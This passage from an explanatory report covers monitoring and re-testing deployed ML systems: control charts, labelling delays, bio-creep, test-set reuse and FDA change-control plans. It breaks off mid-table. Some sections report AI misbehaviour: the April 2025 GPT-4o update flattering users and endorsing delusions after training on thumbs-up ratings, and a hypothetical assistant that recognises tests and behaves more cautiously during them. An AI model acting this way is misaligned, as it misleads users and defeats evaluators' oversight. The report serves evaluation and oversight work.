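Once staff have labelled some cases, they have to decide when a run of errors is more than bad luck. The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, is a standard method from industrial quality control. Let *e* be 1 if the system got a case wrong and 0 if it got it right, and let *c* be the highest error rate staff will tolerate. The chart starts at zero and changes with each labelled case:

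*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *c*).

The chart raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. *C* never falls below zero, because otherwise a good year could push it so low that the alarm for a new failure would be delayed.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) write the chart in another form. They add up the results from each possible starting point to the present and take the worst total, which shows why staff don't need to know when a failure began.

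Suppose a system normally errs on 5% of cases in some group, and staff want to know if this rises to 15%. With *c* = 0.1, each error adds 0.9 and each correct answer subtracts 0.1. At the normal rate, the chart keeps falling back to zero. At the higher rate, it climbs by an average of 0.05 per case. By a rough calculation, a limit of 3 would trigger an alarm about 50 cases after the rise, and a false alarm about once every 1,500 cases. A lower limit would detect the failure sooner but cause more false alarms.

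### How long detection takes

Suppose the system handles 200 cases a day, of which 2% are patients with a particular disease. An update raises the error rate for these patients from 5% to 15%. A simpler calculation than the chart gives the number of labelled cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one, the normal approximation is

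*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

This gives about 44 patients. Staff would expect two errors among them at the old rate and six or seven at the new one. The approximation is slightly optimistic with so few errors. The hospital sees four such patients a day, so reaching 44 takes 11 days if staff label every case, or 110 days if they label a random tenth.

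Detecting the failure from the overall error rate takes far longer. If the system also errs on 5% of other patients, the failure raises the overall rate only from 5% to 5.2%.

| What staff track | Labelled cases needed | Time if they label all | Time if they label a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the subgroup | 44 | 11 days | 110 days |
| Errors in all cases | about 74,000 | about 1 year | about 10 years |

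A system that is updated every week can change again before anyone finds its most recent failure. Even if staff label every case, they get only 28 patients from the subgroup for each version. Combining results from several versions would provide more cases, but the failure would be harder to detect in the combined results if the next update had already fixed it or moved it elsewhere.

Staff with time to label only 20 cases a day could cut detection time from 110 days to 11 by labelling all four of the subgroup's daily patients and 16 others. But they would have to know which subgroup to watch, and they can't know that for a blind spot.

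They could watch many subgroups instead, but they would get more false alarms. With 20 subgroups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. A stricter test that keeps the total risk at 5% needs about 84 patients per subgroup, or 21 days with full labelling. Twenty CUSUM charts with the limit used above would together raise a false alarm about every three weeks.

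Feng and colleagues' version for subgroups also has to correct for the number of groups. They point out that its power depends on how well the chosen groups overlap with the affected patients. If staff track all patients over 75 but the tool fails only on those with kidney disease, correct predictions for the others will make the failure harder to detect.

### Late labels

These times assume that staff learn the correct answer immediately. A readmission label takes up to 30 days, so detection would take about 41 days instead of 11. A system with weekly updates would have changed five more times by then. In Kopanitsa's study, labels typically took one to three days for deterioration on wards, three days to two weeks for sepsis, one to four weeks for the tool that used scans, and two to eight weeks for outpatient diagnosis.

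The delay also means that staff may not get an alarm about a version's failures on a certain type of patient until the developer has replaced that version. They can still warn doctors about the old version's predictions, but they have to test the current version to know whether it also fails on those patients.

### Outcomes that treatment has changed

Labels can also mislead when doctors act on a prediction. In the earlier example, a support programme halves a 40% risk of readmission, so only 20 of 100 patients flagged as high-risk are readmitted instead of 40. A chart that ignored the programme would raise an alarm, although the tool is no worse and is helping patients.

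Feng and colleagues study this problem with a simulated readmission tool. Doctors can respond to a high risk by booking a follow-up appointment within five days. To estimate what would have happened without it, the monitor can use the high-risk patients who got no appointment, and weight each one by

1 ÷ (the chance that such a patient gets no appointment).

If one in five patients gets no appointment, each patient without one counts as five. The hospital has to estimate each patient's chance of getting no appointment, and the result is reliable only if the hospital has recorded everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome. Randomly assigning appointments would make the chances known but would take some decisions away from doctors.

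The correction is harder when doctors trust the tool. If they rely on it so much that only one high-risk patient in 50 gets no appointment, each patient without an appointment counts as 50, and a single unusual result can swing the chart. A hospital may therefore find it hardest to monitor the tools its doctors follow most closely.

The researchers compared several charts in 12 simulated situations. The chart that ignored treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the risk changed for everyone, because follow-up appointments had already made the tool's warnings look less accurate. In some other situations it was among the slowest. The most sensitive of the corrected charts tested whether predicted risks were too extreme in any of the groups it tracked. This chart doesn't need the weights, but its alarm may mean only that the model was poorly calibrated in some small group from the start.

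Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead follow only patients who received no extra treatment. Their chart checks whether a given predicted risk still corresponds to the same actual risk. This works if doctors' decisions depend only on recorded information, or if any bias from unrecorded information stays constant. In their simulations, when the change mostly affected high-risk patients, alarms came much later if doctors trusted the model too much, because they treated nearly all of those patients and few were left to monitor.

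The researchers then simulated monitoring a tool that predicts nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients at a San Francisco hospital. They trained the model on data up to May 2019, locked it and began monitoring in December. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and some patients had been ill with the virus. The alarm could not show which of these changes was responsible. The researchers had also accepted a 20% risk of a false alarm.

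### Monitoring a model that retrains itself

Retraining can delay an alarm or prevent it. In the 2022 simulations, retraining after a large shift delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a small shift, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, because the model often corrected its risk estimates before the chart had enough evidence. Feng and colleagues describe this as a competition between monitoring and updating, and they count it as a success when a model corrects itself quickly.

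The result is less reassuring for users because the chart shows only whether predicted risks are right on average among patients with the same score. A retrained model can pass that test and still make its errors on different patients than before.

The researchers also retrained the nausea model after every 10 patients. They used 40% of the new data for retraining and kept 60% for monitoring, because testing a model on its own training data would be misleading. The AUC rose from 0.59 early in the pandemic to 0.63, and the chart raised no alarm. But splitting the data delayed monitoring of this version until October 2020, about five months after the shift seems to have started. The lack of an alarm therefore doesn't show that the retrained model performed well in the first months of the shift.

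### What clinical programmes have found

Few hospitals have described their monitoring in detail. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study run in simulation, notes that monitoring of AI in radiology is often manual and reactive, and often depends on labels.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a more systematic programme at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Its radiology department uses 17 algorithms that it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images. The team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024:

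- *Daily*, software emails technical staff about crashes and high memory use, and users can report errors.
- *Weekly*, the team checks how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed and whether the images have changed. A new model of scanner triggers an alert.
- *Yearly*, the team reviews each algorithm with its users.

Weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. One maps nerve fibres in the brain, and it stopped because someone had changed the text label on the scans, so the software no longer recognised them. The other outlines organs near the prostate, and it stopped because a change in the computer systems had kept images from reaching it. The team repaired the first algorithm and retired the second because an alternative for it was already in use.

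In another case, an unusually high count revealed that a new user had been approving results from a body composition algorithm, thinking they came from one for kidney stones. The team responded by improving its training materials.

The most informative case for failure modes was an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. When it crashed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 to 44 minutes. They reported the crashes one by one, but each looked unique. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. At the annual review, the team compared many failures and found that the algorithm crashed on large images and very thin slices, which a new type of scanner often produced. The team stopped sending it such images and developed a new model for them.

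A crash is easy to recognise because it produces no result. None of the problems Cook and colleagues describe in detail is a fall in accuracy on a particular kind of patient. This may be because the algorithms stayed accurate, or because the programme is better equipped to find missing results than wrong ones. It relies on people to find wrong results. For three of the algorithms, specialists correct the outlines as part of their normal work, and the team keeps the corrected versions, which provide labels.

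Removing people from the process would remove this source of labels. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals could then no longer use their usual audits, which look for disagreements between readers. The article suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. By the same calculation as before, they would need to re-read about 1,600 to detect a rise in missed abnormalities from 0.5% to 1%.

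Larger health systems can study drift across many sites. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a tool that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. It finds relatively little drift between 2016 and 2019, but warns that hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing care might see more drift. It recommends regular audits and real-time alerts to users when performance is likely to decline.

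Hospitals also have to decide how large a decline should trigger action. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose a review if the AUC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope changes by more than 20%, and they advise each institution to adjust these limits to its own patients and tolerance for risk. If these percentages are relative changes, none of Kopanitsa's four tools would have triggered a review in the first six months, but three would have triggered one based on their later averages.

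### Withholding predictions on unfamiliar cases

A system can reduce the harm from undiscovered failures by *abstaining*, which means giving no prediction when a case looks too unfamiliar. In their diabetes study, Bilionis and colleagues tested a rule based on the average distance between a new case and the most similar cases in the training data. If that distance is above a set limit, the system leaves the case to a clinician. They chose the limit so that the system would abstain on only a small share of cases, such as 5%.

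Abstaining had mixed results. In one dataset, it slightly improved the AUC and narrowed the gaps between income groups. In another, it barely changed the AUC. With abstention, the age groups in that dataset differed more in the share of high-risk weeks the model caught, but less in how often the model predicted a high risk.

The system also withheld more predictions for some groups than for others. The table shows the share of participants for whom it withheld more than a tenth of weekly predictions.

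| Comparison | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and higher family income | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Lower and higher caregiver education | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Younger and older participants | 7.9% | 4.8% |

With 496 participants, each gap amounts to only about six to eight people if the groups are equal in size, so the figures are weak evidence about other populations. But the pattern is plausible, because a group with few examples in the training data will look unfamiliar to the system more often, and its members will then get less help. Their clinicians may be glad to avoid a bad prediction, but they also have more work.

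Abstention can miss new errors on familiar cases. The readmission tool has seen many elderly patients, so unfamiliarity would not cause it to abstain on them after the update. In the diabetes study, predictions were less stable for older participants than for younger ones, yet the system abstained less often on the older participants.

### Searching for likely failures

*Failure mining* uses software to pick out cases that a deployed model has probably got wrong, so that people can check them or developers can train on them. *A Framework for Automatic Failure Mining and Continuous Improvement* (Li, 2026) tested this on models that answer questions by finding the relevant passage in a patient's records. For each question, the model produced several possible answers. A scoring program without access to the correct answers then flagged cases where the model's first choice seemed worse than one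 of its alternatives.

The program found useful failures, but training the models to prefer the alternatives it favoured did not reliably improve them. Training them on the correct answers to the same questions did help, raising the share of exact matches from 0.8% to 4.8% for one model, from 1.3% to 6.1% for another and from 7.2% to 15.3% for a third. Li concludes that mining is useful mainly for choosing which cases to label.

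The experiment simulated a single round of deployment, and even the improved models rarely gave an exact match. Extra training on correct answers could help however the cases were chosen, so the gains don't prove that the program chose better cases than random selection would have. A search of this kind also can't find a mistake if none of the model's alternatives looks better.

Mining could still direct scarce labels to suspicious cases and so shorten the detection times calculated earlier. Staff would then have to keep those labels out of the control chart, or correct for how they chose the cases. Otherwise the chart would show a high error rate simply because staff had looked for errors.

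### Monitoring the inside of the model

All these methods examine a model's answers or the data around it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes also monitoring the model's internal structure. The post gives the hypothetical example of a programming assistant that learns from users. Besides losing its refusals, as described earlier, the assistant might learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them, which would make the results misleading.

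The proposal relies on *interpretability*, research that tries to identify which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. If researchers knew, for example, the 50 internal features that make a model refuse dangerous requests, software could check those features after every batch of updates. This could take less computation than testing huge numbers of prompts, and it might reveal damage earlier, because the features could weaken before the model's answers change.

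Internal monitoring remains a proposal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that current methods describe a model at one moment, and that researchers lack mature ways to follow its mechanisms as it learns. The post includes no experiment in which internal monitoring caught a failure that ordinary tests missed.

Even with better tools, finding the same features after an update would not prove that the model still behaves the same way. The model could keep its refusal features but learn to activate them for fewer requests. Simpler checks on the weights have a similar weakness, as the earlier experiment with rounding intervals illustrates.

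Internal monitoring also requires knowing which mechanism to watch. Refusal is a plausible candidate because developers train for it deliberately and can test it. The readmission tool may have no separate mechanism for making accurate predictions about elderly patients, and nobody had a reason to look for one before the update.

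## Re-testing a system that keeps changing

Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened on real cases. *Re-validation* can find some failures earlier. It means testing a changed system again, either before its continued use or as a condition of it. A developer who updates a model once a year can repeat the original tests in full. Frequent updates leave less time and fewer fresh cases for testing each version, and repeated testing creates statistical problems that a single test doesn't have.

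### A procedure for one update

For the readmission tool, the hospital and the developer would first agree on what triggers a re-test. A change to the weights should trigger one, as should a new prompt or document collection in systems that have them. An alarm from a control chart, a new records system or a move to another hospital should also trigger a re-test, even if the model is locked. They would also set fixed dates for re-tests, to catch shifts that nobody noticed.

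They would then choose which versions to compare. Comparing the new version with the one in use shows what will change for the doctors, while a comparison with the version the hospital originally validated shows how much the tool has changed since validation. In both cases, they have to test the complete tool exactly as the hospital will install it.

The reference set works best in two parts. One is a random sample of recent patients, which allows estimates for the whole population. The other is hand-picked to cover past failures, rare diseases and the kinds of patient that doctors say they no longer check. Scores on the hand-picked part are a poor guide to overall accuracy, but they show whether an old failure has returned. Staff also have to review the labels from time to time, because the right answer can change, as it did after COVID-19 vaccination.

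Next, the developer runs both versions on the same cases and counts new errors and repairs separately. Let *b* be the number of new errors, *c* the number of repairs and *n* the number of cases. The change in accuracy is (*c* − *b*) ÷ *n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) ÷ *n*.

In the earlier example, 1,000 cases gave 45 new errors and 65 repairs. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1, so the true change could be from roughly zero to 4 points. The update certainly introduced errors, but it is uncertain whether the tool improved at all.

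Somebody should then look at the 45 new errors. If elderly patients make up 30% of the cases the old version got right, about 13 or 14 of the new errors would involve them by chance. If 30 of the 45 did, that would suggest a new failure mode. With a chatbot, the developer should run each question several times on both versions. Otherwise, random variation in the wording of its answers will be mistaken for new errors and repairs.

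The hospital can then run the new version silently beside the old one on live patients, showing doctors only the old version's predictions. This tests the new version on current data, including missing and late results. If the hospital sees 200 patients a day and 11% of predictions differ, staff have 22 cases a day to review. Like any silent trial, this can't show how doctors will react to the new predictions.

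The last step is a staged release, first to one ward or a small share of users and then to the rest. The hospital should decide beforehand which results would stop the release, and keep the old version ready to restore. Restoring it doesn't undo decisions doctors have already made, and doctors who had started adjusting to the new version have to switch back. In a system with live learning, restoring a saved copy also erases everything useful the model has learned since that copy was saved.

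### Small losses that add up

Developers rarely require proof that a new version is at least as good as the old one, because that takes too many test cases. Suppose two versions are equally accurate but disagree on 11% of cases. A developer who wants an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than one percentage point of accuracy, with a 5% risk of error, needs about 6,800 labelled cases. Ruling out a loss of more than a tenth of a point takes about 680,000. Developers therefore use a *non-inferiority test*, which checks that the new version is not worse by more than a chosen margin.

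A margin that lets each new version be up to one point worse than its predecessor is harmless once, but after ten approvals the system can be ten points worse, even though every version passed its test. Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug is compared only with the last one approved.

*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studies how bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over a series of approved updates, could arise when a manufacturer updates medical software under automatic approval rules. It judges models by *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition that the model flags, and *specificity*, the share of other patients that it correctly does not flag. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points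 and at least one rose.

In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing models that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure lost points. Each proposal was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but after two of them both measures were lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows results from the paper's 2019 preprint, with one figure for both sensitivity and specificity because they were almost equal.

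| Each proposal has to pass against | Declining proposals: versions approved | Declining proposals: final level | Rising and falling: versions approved | Rising and falling: final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The last approved version | 9.9 | 0.72 | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| The original version | 2.2 | 0.78 | 43.4 | 0.75 |
| All approved versions, with an error budget | 2.0 | 0.78 | 2.9 | 0.80 |

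Testing only against the last approved version let the model lose about 7 points. Testing only against the original version prevented that, but failed once the model had improved, because a later version could lose most of that improvement and still beat the original.

The researchers address this by testing each proposal against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first failure. Because any test could approve a bad version by luck, they also set an *error budget*, a fixed total risk (20% in the simulations). Each new test uses part of this budget, and the manufacturer gets that part back once the test is far enough in the past. In a variant, the manufacturer gets more budget when a version is demonstrably better than the previous benchmark.

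These rules slow down good updates. When every proposed update was 4 points better than the version in use, the average level over the whole simulation was 0.75 to 0.76 with an error budget, 0.77 with tests against only the last version, and 0.79 when the manufacturer could install everything.

A more serious weakness is that the strict rules can fail when conditions change. In a simulation where the proposals were worse on average but looked better at certain moments, the rules approved some of them, and average performance fell to 0.69, compared with 0.71 with no updates. Feng and colleagues also assume that predictions don't affect outcomes, but hospital alerts often do. They doubt that any fully automatic policy can limit errors forever without holding back good updates, and suggest that experts review the whole system every couple of years.

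Losses too small for one test to detect also occur in practice. When Liu and colleagues saved an updated language model to a new file with rounded weights, its scores fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points on three general tests and rose by 1.3 on a fourth. Each change was within one standard error, so a developer looking at that release alone could not have distinguished the changes from noise. The average score fell in all five such events, which came from three separate runs, by a mean of 0.80 points with an uncertainty of 0.24.

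None of these rules directly limits new errors, so the comparison with earlier versions has to count the cases whose results changed as well as the totals.

### Using the same test cases again

Re-testing needs a fixed reference set, but each time developers use the results to decide what to try next, the set becomes a little less independent of the model.

Luck alone can mislead developers who choose a version by its test score. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a system on the same 100 test cases. Each version has a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors are unrelated. The best score will be about 95% on average. If she releases that version and reports its score, she overstates its accuracy by about 5 points, even though she never trained on the test cases.

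*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who exploits lucky test results. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases, learned only whether each had passed, and pushed further in any direction that did. Each test had a 10% risk of wrongly approving a change. In 75% of the simulations, the developer got at least one inferior model approved. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

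The simulated developer was trying to fit the test set, which few real developers would do on purpose. But an automated process that proposes changes and keeps whatever passes could fit the test set without anyone intending it.

One remedy is to reveal as little as possible, ideally only whether a version passed. Stricter thresholds are also necessary. Each result can lead the developer to one of two next versions, so a series of *T* tests has 2*ᵀ* − 1 possible tests. With 15 tests, there are 32,767 possible tests, and dividing a total risk of 10% equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each. Many useful updates would fail at that threshold.

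Three changes recover some of the lost approvals. When a version passes, its share of the risk goes to later tests. The thresholds also account for the similarity between successive versions. Finally, the developer can specify in advance how she expects to update the model, which makes the threshold less strict for versions close to that plan. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 attempts, equal division approved an average of two useful updates and reached a final AUC of 0.75, while the best new method approved an average of 5.5 and reached 0.80. In the simulation with the exploiting developer, all the corrected methods kept the risk of a bad approval near the intended 10%.

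A developer can also keep two reference sets. She can study one to understand new errors and leave the other with someone who reports only a pass or a fail and regularly replaces some of its cases. The new cases need labels, and the developer can't compare results on the updated set with those of old versions unless she has kept those versions and can run them on the new cases too.

### Three hundred cases and no new error

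Suppose a developer tests an update on 300 randomly chosen cases that the old version got right, and the new version gets them all right too. The true rate of new errors could still be about 1%. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.00994, so the developer can rule out only rates above that with 95% confidence. For *n* cases with no errors, the limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

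If a hospital sees 200 patients a day and the old version would get 180 of them right, a new version that gets 1% of those 180 wrong makes nearly two new errors a day. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 test cases.

The limit for a small group is much weaker. If 2% of patients have a certain disease, the 300 cases include about six of them, and six correct answers are compatible with a new-error rate of up to 39%. The system can therefore pass the test and still have a new failure mode in the group where doctors would be least likely to notice it. The calculation assumes a random and independent sample, so it doesn't hold for hand-picked cases or for a set that the developer has used many times to choose between versions.

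### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Larger samples don't help when the tests measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, and gave details of its testing on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

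This was an ordinary release of a model with frozen weights. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. This time the candidate changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

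| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI also ran safety tests, but those that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The expert testers worried more about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

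OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot flattered users and supported even delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version back before paying users.

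In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, separate tests of the parts could not have revealed the problem. The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well.

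A reference set of questions with known answers would also have missed much of this, because a model can flatter users and still answer factual questions correctly. A test for flattery could ask for advice on the same plan twice, as a user who loves it and as one who doubts it, and check whether the model's judgement changes to match the user's opinion. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

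OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it proactively, and its release notes included too little information about it. The company now promises to explain known limitations with each update.

The evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which published no test scores, so outsiders can't check its explanation of the cause. The timeline is better supported, and it shows that the last step of the procedure, rollback, worked. OpenAI could roll back because it still had the old version, and it did so quickly because the failure appeared in many ordinary conversations. A new failure on one rare kind of question would have produced few complaints and, at realistic labelling rates, could have taken months to detect.

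### When an evaluation expires

GPT-4o at least stayed the same between testing and release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, like the columnist in Mint, argues that pre-release evaluations depend on the model not changing. Once a model learns in use, an institute's report on it no longer describes the current version.

The post illustrates this with its imaginary programming assistant, which refuses to write malicious software when evaluators test it. After release, the assistant learns from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss how attacks work, so it knows more about attacks than it did during the tests. Some users also object to its refusals and explain, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it will refuse less and less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

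Continual learning also makes responsibility harder to assign. After an accident, investigators would have to work out whether the original training, the later learning or both caused it. The word "version" becomes unclear too, because nothing marks when a model that has learned from a million conversations becomes a new one. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, share the concern that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour, through poisoned data or by losing its safety training. They see monitoring after release as a possible response, but think much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

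An evaluation of a continually learning model can stay useful for a while, because the model may change slowly. Evaluations of locked models also become outdated when the models' users or their cases change. A developer can measure how fast a learning model's evaluation loses value by running the evaluated version and the current one on the same cases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes four proposals but describes none of them as fully developed.

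*Drift bounds* would require a model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, with an automatic re-test if it moves too far. It is hard to choose how to measure that distance. Limiting how far the weights can move is a poor choice, since Liu and colleagues produced a useless model whose weights were all within their limits. The flip rate between the evaluated version and the current one is closer to what users care about, but it would need separate limits for important groups, in case most of the flips affect one of them.

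*Update logs* would record what data the model learned from and when. With these logs and regularly saved copies of the model, an investigator could find the period in which a failure appeared and see what data arrived then. To show that particular data caused the failure, she would have to repeat the training without that data. The logs may contain private conversations or patients' records, which limits who can inspect them.

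Developers could also keep safety behaviour in stable components, separate from the plastic ones that learn, though according to the post, current models have no such division. Freezing part of a model wouldn't be enough, because the parts that learn can change the frozen part's input and what happens to its output. A fixed filter outside the model would be easier to test separately, but it would catch only the kinds of failure its designers anticipated.

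*Continuous certification* would replace a single approval with ongoing monitoring by regulators, who would see the model's behaviour in real time. They would need lasting access to the training data, the weights and the update process. Frequent testing makes the problem of reused test cases worse, because a model that learns from its conversations may also learn from the tests. Evaluators would have to keep test conversations out of the training data or test a copy of the model with learning switched off.

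### Testing updates in batches

A developer can avoid much of this by collecting the data the system would have learned from, training a separate candidate on it, and releasing the candidate only after it passes re-validation. Users then get the version that the developer tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts that evaluators can test again after each update, and that the leading models were not yet learning continually at scale as of January 2026. Its argument therefore applies mainly to systems that learn while in use, without re-validation before each update takes effect.

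Thomson Reuters worked in roughly this way. Chen and colleagues trained the company's model in separate stages, each of which produced a complete model, and built a low-cost set of tests to check that the model kept its existing skills. Liu and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which an operator can undo minor updates exactly and declares and measures each major version.

Batching updates delays corrections. Suppose the readmission tool fails on two patients a day for a known reason, and the developer has a correction. Two weeks of silent running, 30 days of waiting for outcomes and a week of staged release delay the correction by about seven weeks, during which the tool makes about 100 more of these errors. The hospital can warn doctors in the meantime only because it already knows about the failure.

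Slow pre-release testing is impractical for some kinds of learning. Cursor has to release each version of Tab before it can take the next training step, so if every release took a week to test, it could take only one step a week instead of many a day. Personal and local copies also multiply the testing required. A developer who can test one shared model thoroughly may be unable to do the same for separate copies at 200 hospitals, let alone a copy for every user of a chatbot.

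Larger batches also combine more changes, so each release may flip more cases, and the cause of a failure is harder to find. But users have longer to learn where each version fails, and the developer can gather more evidence about it. Suppose a hospital can label 3,000 fresh cases a quarter that the old version got right. If it tests a single quarterly release on all of them and sees no new errors, it can rule out a new-error rate above 0.1%. If the same labels are spread over 13 weekly releases, each release gets about 230 cases, and the hospital can rule out only rates above 1.3%.

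When a new version is released every five hours, there is time to collect hardly any new labels between releases, and none for outcomes that take 30 days to arrive. The checks before release are then mostly automated tests on old cases, which are fast but can find only the failures that someone thought to include. The faulty GPT-4o update was released to the public even though it had gone through slower checks, including expert testing and a trial on real users.

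## Rules for medical devices and other high-risk systems that change after approval

A regulator usually approves a medical device as it stands on the day of the decision. If the device contains a model that the maker wants to keep improving, the regulator can require the model to stay locked, or it can review every significant change, which takes time. US law now also lets a maker get some future changes approved in advance. European law has a similar provision for AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

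### From locked devices to planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most devices through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need a full premarket approval. The maker generally needs a new submission for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as retraining a model easily can.

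The first AI devices that FDA authorised were mostly locked, meaning that their algorithms did not change with use. In April 2019 the agency published a discussion paper that introduced the *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes a maker may make to a device and how the maker will test each one. A regulator approves the plan in advance. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker with an authorised plan can make changes consistent with it without a new submission.

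FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how makers of AI devices should write these plans. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still recommends the same three parts for each plan. Plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in a January 2025 webinar, so a maker can still submit each change separately.

The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the 2025 guidance, like FDA's other guidance, creates no legally enforceable duties. But the statute requires makers to follow a plan once FDA has authorised it. FDA would generally treat a device that departs from its plan as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek an injunction.

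### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others, against the unmodified device.

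If the readmission tool counts as a medical device, its plan might let the developer retrain it every quarter on new discharges, as long as its sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed levels. The FDA would review these rules once, and the developer would apply them to every new version.

FDA recommends that makers keep test data separate from training data and generally collect the two at different hospitals. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which prevents some but not all of the bio-creep described earlier. Suppose the original tool caught 80% of readmissions and a few good updates raised this to 88%. If the rules allowed each version to be one point worse than the last, eight poor updates could each pass both comparisons and together bring the tool back to 80%.

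If a version fails its tests, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The maker may test again if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable when, say, someone loaded the wrong file. But a maker who keeps retesting on the same cases has more chances to pass by luck.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a plan works as intended but still leaves users exposed to risk. An imaging system highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to work faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity don't fall below set levels. The retrained model processes images 20% faster and performs as well as before, so the maker can release it without asking FDA again.

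However, sensitivity and specificity are totals, so they can stay the same even when an update introduces new errors. If the old and new versions each find 900 of 1,000 cancers, sensitivity has not changed, but the old version could have found all 100 cancers that the new one misses. The compatibility score would then be only 0.89 (800 ÷ 900). Under the guidance, makers propose their own measures, so a maker could add a limit on new errors to the plan's pass marks.

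### What a plan can cover

FDA asks makers to include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It names three types that may be suitable:

| Type of change | Example for the readmission tool |
|---|---|
| Better performance from retraining on new data of the same kind | Retraining on last year's discharges |
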